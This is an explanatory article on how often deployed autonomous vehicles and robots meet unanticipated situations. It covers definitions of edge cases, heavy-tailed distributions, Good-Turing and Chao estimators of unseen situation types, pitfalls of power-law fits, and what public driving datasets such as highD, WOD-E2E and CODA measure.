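# How Often Deployed Autonomous Systems Meet Situations Nobody Anticipated, and What That Means for Testing

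## What counts as a new situation, and what a heavy tail is

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and warehouse machines work among people and objects that their developers do not control. Developers train the software on recorded examples, test it against a catalogue of situations, and list hazards to design around. This preparation is finite, so a system in daily use eventually meets something that none of it covered. How often that happens affects how much a developer can learn from testing before release. To count new situations, we first need to define what makes a situation new.

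Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, compares two similar street scenes in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In the first, a pedestrian stands at a corner with one hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. A car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. In the second, a road worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole. Now the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow". Koopman's point is that any respectable training set already contains people, poles and stop signs. Neither scene would therefore add to a count of unfamiliar objects. The essential difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues help only sometimes, because the roadworks may be around a corner, and a detailed map may contain errors or not exist for that street.

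### New compared with what

Whether a situation is new depends on what it is compared with. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines novelty using a stated record of past experience, a measure of how much two states of the world differ for the task at hand, and a threshold. A state is novel if it differs from every state in the record by more than the threshold, so a higher threshold makes fewer states novel. Analysts also choose how much difference matters when they sort events into situation types, meaning classes of situations that an estimate treats as the same. "Person near stop sign" can count as one type or several, so every count of types depends on how finely the analyst divides the classes.

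The three obvious reference sets for a deployed system are the training data, the test catalogue and the designers' expectations, and they often differ. Koopman reports that his team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Engineers expect road workers to wear yellow vests, so the situation was new relative to the training data but not to the designers' expectations.

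A situation can also be in the recorded data but missing from both the catalogue and the hazard list. For example, a fleet might have dozens of clips of people carrying mattresses across a street, though nobody at the company ever thought of that situation or wrote a test for it. Electric scooters were probably missing from all three when they first appeared. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that nobody foresaw them, that many detection datasets lack them, and that a detector would generally class the rider as a pedestrian.

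Two companies' counts of "new situations" are not directly comparable if each counts what is new to its own system. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that, for artificial agents in general, two agents face the same novelty only if their earlier experience was identical. It therefore defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agents are in them. The experience-based definition is more useful for studying surprise in operation, provided that whoever reports a figure also names the reference set of earlier experience.

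### Edge cases, common and rare

Most people in the industry say "edge case" where a statistician might say "novelty", and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Koopman defines edge cases as things "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data". This includes rare objects, rare combinations of common objects, and things that occur every day but were absent where the data was collected, such as construction vests when the recording cars avoided construction zones.

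Others reserve "edge case" for rare situations. Tech Brew (2026), reporting on Waymo robotaxis' trouble with school buses, wrote that many such incidents are not edge cases because they are relatively common. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, record that Koopman's earlier definition also rested on rarity. They adopt a later version of his definition that adds novelty, so scooters could count as an edge case when they first appeared, even if they weren't rare. They find no agreed threshold for rarity. The definition they follow also separates an edge case, where one parameter reaches an extreme, from a corner case, where ordinary conditions combine into something unusual. By that definition the worker with the stop sign is a corner case, although they acknowledge that most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

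The data-based definition has the advantage that a developer can check it. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as a new observation x with label y whose probability under the training data, P(x, y), is close to zero. They point out that an earlier taxonomy listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. Under their definition, fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training set.

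Outsiders seldom see the training data, so they cannot tell from a crash report or a news story whether the event was an edge case in this sense. Koopman also goes further than the definition requires when he says that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. That makes it pointless to ask what share of such mistakes come from edge cases, since the answer is always all of them. Learned systems also sometimes err on inputs much like their training data. It seems better to use "edge case" to describe the data and to record failures separately.

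### Occurrence, failure and severity

The phrase "long tail" can refer to three different distributions: how often each situation type occurs, how often each type makes the system fail, and how bad the failures are. Safety standards already combine them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites the car industry's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a single situation type, let p be its share of all encounters, f the chance that the system fails when it meets that type, and s the average harm per failure. The type contributes p × f × s to the total risk per encounter, which is the sum over all types.

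An example with invented numbers from Wiesbrock (2026), *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why p and f need separate treatment. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the mix and measures 86% for the same classifier. At the ratio the paper gives for Germany, about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, a test catalogue that lists situations without their frequencies does not determine the overall failure rate.

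A heavy tail in one distribution does not imply a heavy tail in another. Suppose a delivery robot halts whenever it is unsure. It might meet thousands of rare situation types, stop harmlessly at nearly all of them, and have most of its collisions with glass doors that it passes every morning. Its occurrences would then have a heavy tail, but its failures would not. Boult and colleagues also found that novelty can be harmless, in a simulation of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller did as well as before when they changed gravity or the length of the pole, even though its internal model still held the old values, but a steady sideways force made it worse. Severity can also change which situation types matter most, because a rare type with terrible outcomes may add as much risk as a frequent type with mild ones.

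Published work often conflates the three. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of "long-tail" driving clips, uses a language model to score each clip from 1 to 10. Low scores mean routine driving, 7 and 8 mean safety-critical interactions, and 9 and 10 mean extremely rare events with imminent collision risk or highly atypical hazards. A high score therefore mixes rarity with danger and doesn't show how often a situation occurs. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that the "long-tail challenge" had no clear definition. They trace the name to a curve that shows something different again, the cost of development rising as events become less frequent.

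### Light tails and heavy tails

The simplest way to picture a tail is to rank every situation type from most to least common and plot how often each occurs. Words in a text are a familiar example, since a few, such as "and", appear constantly, while many are as rare as "ephemeral". *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) describes the best-known case, Zipf's law, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank.

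When types of situation are ranked from most to least frequent, a light tail is one where frequency falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next and soon becomes negligible. In a heavy tail, frequency falls only as a power of the rank. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys how the number of distinct types seen in n independent encounters grows in each case. With a light tail, it grows like the logarithm of n. If the frequency at rank j is proportional to j^(−1/β), where the tail exponent β is between 0 and 1, it grows like n^β. When β is near 0, the number of types barely grows, and when β is near 1, the rate of new types hardly declines however much data comes in.

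The table uses two sets of invented frequencies. In the light-tailed case, each type is half as common as the one before. In the heavy-tailed case, frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, which gives β = 0.5.

| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest type | 50% | 61% |
| Share of everything beyond the ten commonest | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Expected distinct types after 1,000 encounters | about 10 | about 43 |
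| Expected distinct types after 1,000,000 encounters | about 20 | about 1,380 |

The most common type makes up a larger share of encounters in the heavy case, so you can't tell from routine traffic how many rarer types there are. A thousand times more data adds over 1,300 types in the heavy case and ten in the other. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct types found against miles or events. The unseen mass is the probability that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet seen, and statisticians can estimate it from the types already observed.

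Mathematicians usually define heavy tails for a quantity with a size, such as wealth or the magnitude of an earthquake. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart call the distribution of a variable X heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every μ > 0 the ratio P(X > x) / e^(−μx) takes arbitrarily large values as x increases. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) concerns a tail of this kind in how far driving behaviour strays from the normal. Such a result bears on how extreme behaviour gets but does not show how many kinds of situation there are.

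Situation types have no size, so the formal test for a heavy tail has to treat their rank as the variable, and the match is still imperfect. Frequencies that fall like e^(−√j) pass the test, yet the number of types they generate grows only like the square of log n, so β is 0. Here "heavy tail" has the narrower meaning that matters for testing, which is that very many individually rare types together hold a share of encounters that shrinks only slowly as data accumulate. Nair and colleagues also warn that researchers in field after field have announced heavy tails based on flawed statistics and later had to withdraw some of the claims, including claims about the structure of the internet and of power grids.

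### Where so many rare types come from

Ordinary features can combine to produce a very large number of situations. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents driving conditions as tuples, with one value for each attribute. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) builds on a widely adopted scheme from the German PEGASUS project, which groups the attributes into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. In a hypothetical example, ten attributes with five ordinary values each give 9,765,625 combinations, and an eleventh such attribute raises that to nearly 49 million.

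Liu and Feng treat rarity as a separate difficulty from this growth in dimensions. A single well-understood type of crash that happens once in a hundred million miles is hard to sample, but it does not by itself create a heavy tail. Rarity also makes learning harder. If only one training example in a million carries useful information about safety, then under Liu and Feng's assumptions the estimate that guides training has at least a million times the variance it would have if it used only the informative examples.

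A large number of combinations doesn't establish a heavy tail either. Twenty independent yes-or-no features, each with a 50% chance of being present, produce about a million equally rare combinations. Nearly every one of the first thousand encounters would then be "new", but the distinctions would be too fine to be useful. Aitchison and colleagues show that Zipf's law tends to appear when many features share a hidden cause, but need not when each feature has its own independent cause. Snow could be a shared cause in traffic, since it changes the road surface, people's clothing and the camera image together. That makes a heavy tail plausible for driving, but their data were words, neural activity and protein sequences, and their argument gives no value of β for roads. The classes also have to be coarse enough to be meaningful. They should distinguish whether the pole is fixed in the ground,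 because that changes what the car must do, but normally not the colour of the pedestrian's shoes.

### Terms for reading the evidence

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as places, weather, speeds and times of day. New situations occur inside that domain as well as at its borders. Koopman and Widen stress that a driverless car must itself detect when it has left the domain.

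A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a system whose parts are all working as built. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but resembles nothing in the training data. The camera works and the software runs, but the car may not stop. If the software mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, no harm follows.

A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety driver, the person on board who can take over, ends autonomous mode during testing. Once cars run without a safety driver, many companies rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a vehicle that is stuck or whose software has low confidence in what to do.

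Exposure is the number of miles, hours or tasks over which somebody counted events. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Converting either count to a rate per mile requires the number of miles driven in the same period.

The remaining discussion covers two questions. The first is what shape the tail has. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that the tail is so long that new situations never stop coming, which is in effect a claim that β is high. Koopman (2018) was more cautious and put a question mark in the title of his slide on the subject, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The second question is what each possible shape implies for testing, including how far the residual failure rate can fall. This is the rate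 of failures still expected after developers have fixed the faults found so far. Koopman argued in 2018 that a heavy enough tail would limit how safe a system can become through finding and fixing faults.

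## Estimating the chance that the next situation is new

A log of the situations a fleet has already met gives some evidence about whether the next one will be new. If almost every type in the log has turned up dozens of times, the next event will probably be familiar, but if half the types have turned up only once, many more are probably still to come. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces the formal version of this idea to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Statisticians have since applied it to butterflies, vocabularies and immune cells.

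### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a log holds n events, and f1 is the number of situation types that occur in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a type not yet in the log is f1/n.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions an intuitive way to read the formula. If we take one event out of the log, its type disappears from the other n − 1 only if that event was a singleton, the only event of its type. If we do this for every event in turn, f1 of the n removed events would have been new to the rest of the log.

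The same result can be derived algebraically. Let p be one type's share of all encounters. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n independent events is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all types gives the expected value of f1, and dividing by n leaves the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1). The factor (1 − p)^(n−1) is the chance that the type is absent from n − 1 events, and an absent type adds p to the unseen mass, so this sum is also the expected unseen mass after n − 1 events. The result holds for any shape of tail, provided that events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

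Suppose a log of 10,000 events contains 2,400 types, of which 1,200 occur once and 300 occur twice. The estimated chance that the next event is of a new type, called the unseen mass, is 1,200/10,000, or 12%. If the fleet logs one event per 20,000 miles, the log covers 200 million miles, and a new type should turn up about every 167,000 miles (20,000 divided by 0.12).

Skorski gives the estimator's mean squared error as roughly [2f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)]/n, where f2 is the number of types that occur twice. For the invented log, the typical error is 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for twice that error in either direction gives a range of 11.2% to 12.8%, or one new type every 156,000 to 179,000 miles. Even for the least favourable distribution, the mean squared error is about 0.608/n, so the typical error at 10,000 events is less than 0.8 percentage points.

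An error of that size is small next to 12% but much larger than an unseen mass of 0.01%. In a light-tailed distribution where each type is half as common as the one before, a log of 10,000 events contains between one and two singletons on average, so the estimate can be zero, 0.01% or 0.02% by chance. A log without singletons does not prove that every type has been seen. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can keep the relative error in the unseen mass small for every distribution. Their proof uses pairs of light-tailed distributions that can produce identical logs although their true unseen masses differ by a factor of 7/5.

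The Good–Turing estimate works better with heavy tails. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), it fails in relative terms mainly when tails are very light. For power-law tails the estimate converges, and Ayed (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, shows that essentially no other method converges faster. The estimate is therefore most reliable when there is a lot left to discover, which helps in deciding whether to keep testing.

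### The discovery curve and its exponent

The unseen mass is also the slope of the discovery curve, because it is the expected number of new types per additional event. If the number of distinct types grows as n^β, the slope falls as n^(β−1). Reducing the unseen mass to a tenth then takes 10^(1/(1−β)) times as much data. The table applies this model to the invented log, starting from an unseen mass of 12% at 200 million miles.

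| β | Unseen mass after ten times the data | Data needed for a tenfold cut | Total miles for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 18 times | 3.6 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 100 times | 20 billion |
| 0.8 | 7.6% | 100,000 times | 20 trillion |

All three rows begin with the same log size and the same 12%, so a developer can't predict from the current rate of new types alone how quickly that rate will fall. The developer also needs an estimate of β, and it has to be the β of situation types because the failure rates of individual software faults have their own distribution.

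One way to estimate β is to plot the frequency of each kind of situation against its rank, with both axes logarithmic. Frequency in a heavy tail falls as rank^(−1/β), so the plot is a straight line with a slope of −1/β. A slope of −2 gives β = 0.5, and a slope of −1.25 gives β = 0.8.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends a second method, which is to divide the number of singletons by the number of distinct types. For the invented log, this gives 1,200/2,400, or 0.5. Under a power law, the ratio settles at β, because more data turn some singletons into repeats but also add enough new singletons to keep the ratio steady. The naturalist Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s, had already noticed that the ratio seemed to stay constant.

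Neither method shows how long the power law will last. Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, describe three stages of a discovery curve. At first nearly everything is new and the curve is a straight line, then it bends into a power law, and finally it flattens as the finite stock of types runs out. Most of the datasets they examined, which include texts and microbial samples, never reached the flat stage. A value of β therefore describes the stretch of data used to estimate it. A very young log will give a β near 1 almost regardless of the tail's shape.

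### How far ahead a log can forecast

When Corbet came home, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story with Corbet's figures: 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice, 44 caught three times and so on. The answer, in the form that Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later gave it, is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on through the table, which comes to 75. For a further sample t times as large as the first, the general formula is

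f1 × t − f2 × t² + f3 × t³ − …

This works well up to t = 1, when the total amount of data has doubled. The squared error at that point is at most on the order of n, so for 10,000 events the forecast should be off by about 100 types. Beyond t = 1, the powers of t grow so quickly that a few common types can dominate the sum. Orlitsky and colleagues limit this effect by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. They prove that such forecasts can work until t reaches some multiple of log n, and that no method can do better for every distribution. Going from 10,000 events to 10 million raises log n only from 9.2 to 16.1.

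Empirical tests suggest a similar limit. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested many methods on real and simulated data and found that the better extrapolation methods were accurate for samples up to about ten times the observed size. But according to the table above, a tenfold cut in unseen mass takes 18 times the data at β = 0.2 and 100 times at β = 0.5. Without an assumption about the tail, testers cannot reliably predict from a log when new situations will be ten times rarer.

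If the developer does assume a power law, it can forecast much further ahead. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (Favaro and Naulet, 2021) proves that the logarithm of t can then grow almost as fast as n^(β/2). With S distinct types so far, t times as much new data should add S × [(1 + t)^β − 1] types. For the invented log with β = 0.5, another 200 million miles would add about 990 types, and continuing to a total of 20 billion miles would add 21,600.

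The second of those forecasts depends almost entirely on the power-law assumption. Favaro and Naulet warn that data can reject a power law but never confirm one, and they advise against relying on such a forecast without outside knowledge of how the data arise. Eriksson's tests are another reason for caution. He compared methods that assume a power law with methods that don't, using *Hamlet*, butterfly records, online messages, genome fragments and simulated packs of trading cards. Neither kind was consistently better, even for distant forecasts, where the power-law methods have stronger guarantees.

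### Why Chao's estimate is only a lower bound

The usual quick estimate of how many situation types exist in total comes from the statistician Anne Chao. It adds the number of types in the log to an estimate of f0, the number missing from it. Apart from a correction factor close to one, her estimate of f0 is f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of types logged exactly once and exactly twice.

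*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) derives the inequality from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In a slightly simplified version, let λ be the expected number of times a type occurs in the log. The type is missing with probability e^(−λ), occurs once with probability λe^(−λ), and occurs twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summed over all types, these probabilities give the expected f0, f1 and f2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of e^(−λ) times the sum of λ²e^(−λ) is at least the square of the sum of λe^(−λ), so the expected f0 times twice the expected f2 is at least the square of the expected f1.

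The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common. Otherwise some types are so rare that they almost never appear. They add to f0 but very little to f1 or f2, so the formula misses them.

For the invented log, the bound is 1,200²/600, or 2,400 missing types, for a total of at least 4,800. If the tail is a power law with β = 0.5, the number of types has no limit, and the lower bound on the total will always be about twice the number already found. With 100 times the data, the developer would have seen 24,000 types, and the formula would give "at least 48,000". A bound that keeps rising as the log grows suggests that the tail may be heavy. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple estimators of this kind did well on several simulated populations but tended to be too low when types varied a lot in frequency and the sample covered only 1% to 5% of the population.

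The total number of types is the wrong quantity for most testing decisions. Eriksson distinguishes how much one could ever discover from how much one will discover in a given period, and only the second depends on how often the missing types occur. A million missing types that together make up one encounter in a billion would matter less than a single missing type that makes up one in a thousand, unless the million had far worse consequences. Completeness tests for driving datasets have the same limitation when they borrow from the coupon-collector problem, which concerns how long it takes to collect every item in a finite set.

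### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a type of situation once seldom gives a developer enough data to train or test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the unseen mass to include types with too few examples. The extended measure, B(τ), is the total probability of all types that occur fewer than τ times in the data. When τ = 1, it equals the ordinary unseen mass.

Pal and colleagues computed it for wearable motion sensors and for hospital records. The sensor data were 1,674 short recordings in 12 classes of activity, such as walking or falling backwards. The hospital data were 275 admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. In both cases the result was 94.9% at τ = 5, so about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. They take the match as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning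 in use.

The match is much less impressive given how they formed the types. They list recording counts for five of the activities, and the smallest is 122, so with activity as the type, all five are far above the threshold of five. The 95% appears only when they also divide the recordings by sensor tilt, movement energy and speed of rotation, using finer bins than in the rest of their analysis. It takes at least 398 bins of at most four recordings to hold 94.9% of 1,674 recordings. In a second set of sensor data, from two people, dividing 14 activities into 78 combined types also raised the measure. Those recordings overlap by half as well, so neighbouring ones are far from independent.

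The hospital figure could arise without a heavy tail. If 150 diagnoses were equally common, each would occur fewer than two times on average in 275 admissions, and about 96% of the probability would belong to diagnoses with fewer than five cases. A sample this small gives a figure near 95% for a wide range of distributions.

The measure is also misnamed. Pal and colleagues present it as a Good–Turing method, but they calculate their results from plug-in frequencies, which treat each type's share of the data as its true probability. A type missing from the data then has probability zero, so at τ = 1 the calculation returns zero for any dataset. The Good–Turing estimate for types seen r times is (r + 1) × f_(r+1)/n, where f_(r+1) is the number of types seen r + 1 times. Summed over r = 0 to 4, this gives the share of observations that belong to types seen at most five times, whereas the plug-in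 version stops at types seen at most four times. Correcting the method could therefore only raise the 95%, and probably not by much, but it makes a decisive difference at low thresholds, which concern genuinely new situations.

Pal and colleagues also describe a ceiling that thin coverage places on accuracy. In their equation, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on well-covered and thinly covered types, weighted by their shares. That is true of any predictor, but it sets a ceiling only if accuracy on the thinly covered types is known to be low. A sensor that recognises walking at one tilt may do just as well in the next tilt bin. The threshold is still a good idea for driving logs if the types are coarse enough for an absence of examples to be informative.

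### How power-law fits mislead

Any claim about β depends on fitting a curve to noisy counts, and a line that looks straight on logarithmic axes is weak evidence because many other curves look straight over a limited range. Allegri and colleagues follow a stricter procedure that is now common:

1. Choose a cutoff above which the power law should hold, and estimate the exponent from the data above it.
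2. Work out how often data that truly followed the fitted law would stray from it as far as the real data do. If the answer is 10% or less, reject the law.
3. Fit rival distributions to the same data and compare them, with a penalty for extra parameters.

The cutoff in a fit of this kind excludes situation types below some minimum frequency, because counts of one or two are mostly noise. But future discoveries come from the rarest types, so the fit extends a slope measured among fairly common situations to situations that nobody has recorded.

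A study of how far people travel illustrates several other traps. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) analysed 2.1 billion movements of 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile in early 2020. For nearly two decades, researchers had described travel distances as a power law. The rival view is that distances within a neighbourhood, a city or a region are each roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and that pooling them produces a distribution that looks like a power law.

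When Ferres and Gonçalves replaced a fixed cutoff of 0.5 km with one chosen for each person, only 43.6% of the classifications stayed the same, although the overall direction of their findings did not change. The choice of rival distribution also mattered. A truncated power law described the pooled distances well, with an exponent of 1.66 before lockdown, but the lognormal fit better in every period when the two were compared directly.

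To test for a mixture, they compared the longest fifth of each person's trips with pooled samples of the same size. The power law failed for 52.9% of individuals but only 16.7% of the pooled samples, so the pattern seems to come largely from the pooling. In a sample of two million trips, it failed at 97% to 98% of possible cutoffs. It passed in smaller samples, but the paper is inconsistent about how small. The abstract puts the change at ten thousand points, and the discussion puts it somewhere beyond a hundred thousand.

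The exponent itself was poor evidence. It rose to 1.74 under lockdown, as the mixture theory predicts when long trips disappear. But when Ferres and Gonçalves reweighted the travellers from before lockdown to match those during it, the exponent rose even further, although nobody's travel had changed. A robotaxi company's exponent could change for the same reason if the company shifted its cars from suburbs to city centres.

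Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They report that a mixture of four distance bands reproduces the pooled curve almost perfectly, but they had cut the bands from that same curve, so a close match was nearly guaranteed. Their own tests also show that the lognormal is only an approximation, and the data cover one country during a few unusual weeks. Still, the comparison between individuals and pooled samples doesn't depend on the four bands, and it is hard to reconcile with each traveller following a power law.

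Travel distances are sizes, not situation types, but pooling can distort a discovery curve in much the same way. As an invented example, suppose a company pools logs from 100 equally busy sites. Each site has its own situation types, each half as common as the one before, so every site's distribution has a light tail. The pooled log would contain about 85 types after 100 events and 365 after 1,000, which suggests a β of 0.63. Extending that line predicts about 6,700 types at 100,000 events. The true number would be about 1,030, because the apparent β drops to 0.28 over the next tenfold increase in data and to 0.17 over the one after. Plotting each site separately would have exposed the mistake early.

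### What a usable log needs

The estimate requires independent events, but vehicles often meet situations in clusters. Thirty cars may encounter the same marathon on one morning, and one bad software build can cause many disengagements. If the log records the marathon thirty times, it looks like a common type although only one occasion produced it. The count of singletons is then too low, and so is the estimate of the unseen mass.

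Ecologists have the same trouble with flocks and shoals. Chao and Colwell treat a trap, a plot or a timed survey as the independent unit and count the species that appear in exactly one unit. Eriksson likewise argues that days of butterfly collecting are more plausibly independent than single butterflies. For a fleet, the expected number of new types per additional day is the number of types seen on only one day, divided by the number of days. Suppose the invented log covers 500 days of 400,000 miles each, and 1,500 types appear on only one day. The estimate is then three new types a day, or one every 133,000 miles instead of every 167,000.

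The distribution also has to stay the same from the logged period to the forecast period. A new city, a first winter or a change in the software can break this condition. Eriksson's forecasts for online messages worked when he shuffled the messages but failed when he kept them in their true order. He suggests using the first part of a dataset to predict the rest, which a developer can do with any dated log. If the later months contain far more new types than a forecast from the earlier months predicted, a forecast for next year deserves little trust.

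Labels need the same stability, because the estimate depends heavily on entries that occur only once. Schmitz and Rahmann note that errors in reading DNA create false singletons, and that many biologists delete all singletons before analysis. That would reduce a Good–Turing estimate to zero. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* takes a better approach and estimates the true number of singletons from the types that occur more often. In a driving log, the equivalent error is filing a familiar scene under a new name. If 200 of the 1,200 singletons were mistakes of this kind, the unseen mass would be 10% instead of 12%. The opposite mistake, filing a strange scene under the nearest existing heading, makes novelty look rarer than it is. It therefore makes sense to have a second person check every singleton and a sample of the entries in large classes.

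Finally, the log must record exposure, meaning miles driven, and use a fixed rule for what counts as an event. The 12% is a share of events, so converting it to a rate per mile requires the event rate, here one per 20,000 miles. If a more sensitive trigger logged an event every 10,000 miles and the unseen mass stayed at 12%, a new type would turn up every 83,000 miles, even though the roads had not changed. The trigger also limits what the log can contain. When a car passes a hazard without detecting it and nothing happens, there is usually no log entry, and no estimate based on the log will count that type among the unseen.

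## What driving-scenario and edge-case datasets measure

Few developers publish a log of every event, its type and the miles driven, so researchers outside the companies mostly work with public datasets of driving scenes. Some of these datasets sample ordinary traffic, and researchers can use them to measure the frequency of anything common enough to appear. Others contain only strange or dangerous scenes that the makers selected from a much larger archive. Researchers can't get frequencies from these collections alone, because the makers decided how many scenes of each kind to keep. They can still calculate an overall rate if the makers publish how much driving they searched and what share of it met their criteria.

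### Samples of ordinary traffic

The highD dataset samples ordinary traffic. Drones filmed cars and trucks at six places on German motorways, capturing more than 40,000 km of driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the one under study and counted ten kinds of scenario around it. They found 102,308 cases of following another vehicle that held its speed, 2,992 of another vehicle cutting in, and 819 of merging into an occupied lane. That is about one cut-in for every 37 vehicles during the short time each was in view.

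These counts are usable frequencies for similar stretches of motorway, but the sample is too small for rare events. An event that happens once in a million kilometres has only a 4% chance of appearing in 40,000 km. The data also consist of vehicle tracks, so a mattress on the road would show up, if at all, as a few cars swerving with no recorded cause.

### Collections of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's hand-picked long-tail dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long with video from eight cameras. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although clips of that length would add up to about 22. The clips fall into 11 groups, including construction, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. For most groups, Waymo applied rules to labels its own software had attached to the recordings, looking for events such as a cyclist losing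 control nearby or a fire at the roadside. For a group called "Spotlight", staff used the language model Gemini to search for particular unusual objects.

Xu and colleagues tried the procedure on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. If we assume for illustration that each scene lasted 20 seconds at 30 mph, those miles would contain about 12,400 scenes, or about one for every 500 miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would then meet about two a month, which is more often than the term "long tail" suggests.

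The 0.03% rate covers all such scenes together. Xu and colleagues do not break it down by situation type, and they do not say that the released clips came from those miles. The 12,400 scenes could be a few dozen situations repeated hundreds of times or thousands of different ones, which would imply very different values of β. The rules also limit what the search can find. If the labelling software missed a hazard, or nobody thought to search for an object, the scene probably stayed in the 99.97% counted as ordinary.

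*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an older collection of still images. Each object included had to block the car's path or be about to, and had to be either outside the common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, or an unusual example of one. The collection has 1,500 scenes from three earlier datasets, containing 5,937 such objects in 34 classes. The largest source, ONCE, holds a million scenes from Chinese cities. Software grouped the laser-scanner points into objects, then removed background such as buildings and anything an existing detector recognised. About 10% of the scenes remained. People checked those and kept 1,057, or about 0.1% of the million.

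That 0.1% is probably an underestimate. Li and colleagues also ran the software on a German dataset in which people had picked out the corner cases by hand. It found 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones, or 64% and 40% with a looser standard for a match. Many suitable scenes in ONCE may therefore never have reached the reviewers. Li and colleagues also describe the counts per class as long-tailed, in line with Zipf's law, but most of the collection consists of traffic cones, barriers and similar objects, which are common at roadworks. They qualified because the reference list of common classes did not include them, so the class counts depend on the filter as well as on how often objects appear on the road.

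| | highD | WOD-E2E | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Vehicle tracks, over 40,000 km | 4,021 video clips | 1,500 images |
| Selection rule | Everything at six motorway sites | Rules for 11 groups, then human review | Object is in the way and unfamiliar |
| Stated rarity | None | 0.03% of 6.4 million miles | 0.1% of a million scenes in ONCE |
| Frequency of each situation type | Yes, for common manoeuvres | No | No |

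The two reported rarity figures are not comparable because one is a share of miles, the other is a share of images, and their selection rules differ. Researchers have put more effort into collecting corner cases than into counting how often they occur. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies and found that 87 identify or generate corner cases, although their search terms favoured such work.

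### How current models score on rare scenes

For each Waymo clip, a model uses the recording to propose a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. If the model's path stays close to one of these, it gets that path's score. At higher speeds, this means staying within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at three seconds, with wider limits at five. Outside those limits the score drops quickly, to a tenth at twice the permitted distance. If several rated paths are near, the highest resulting score counts. The minimum final score is 4, even for a model that turns the wrong way in every clip.

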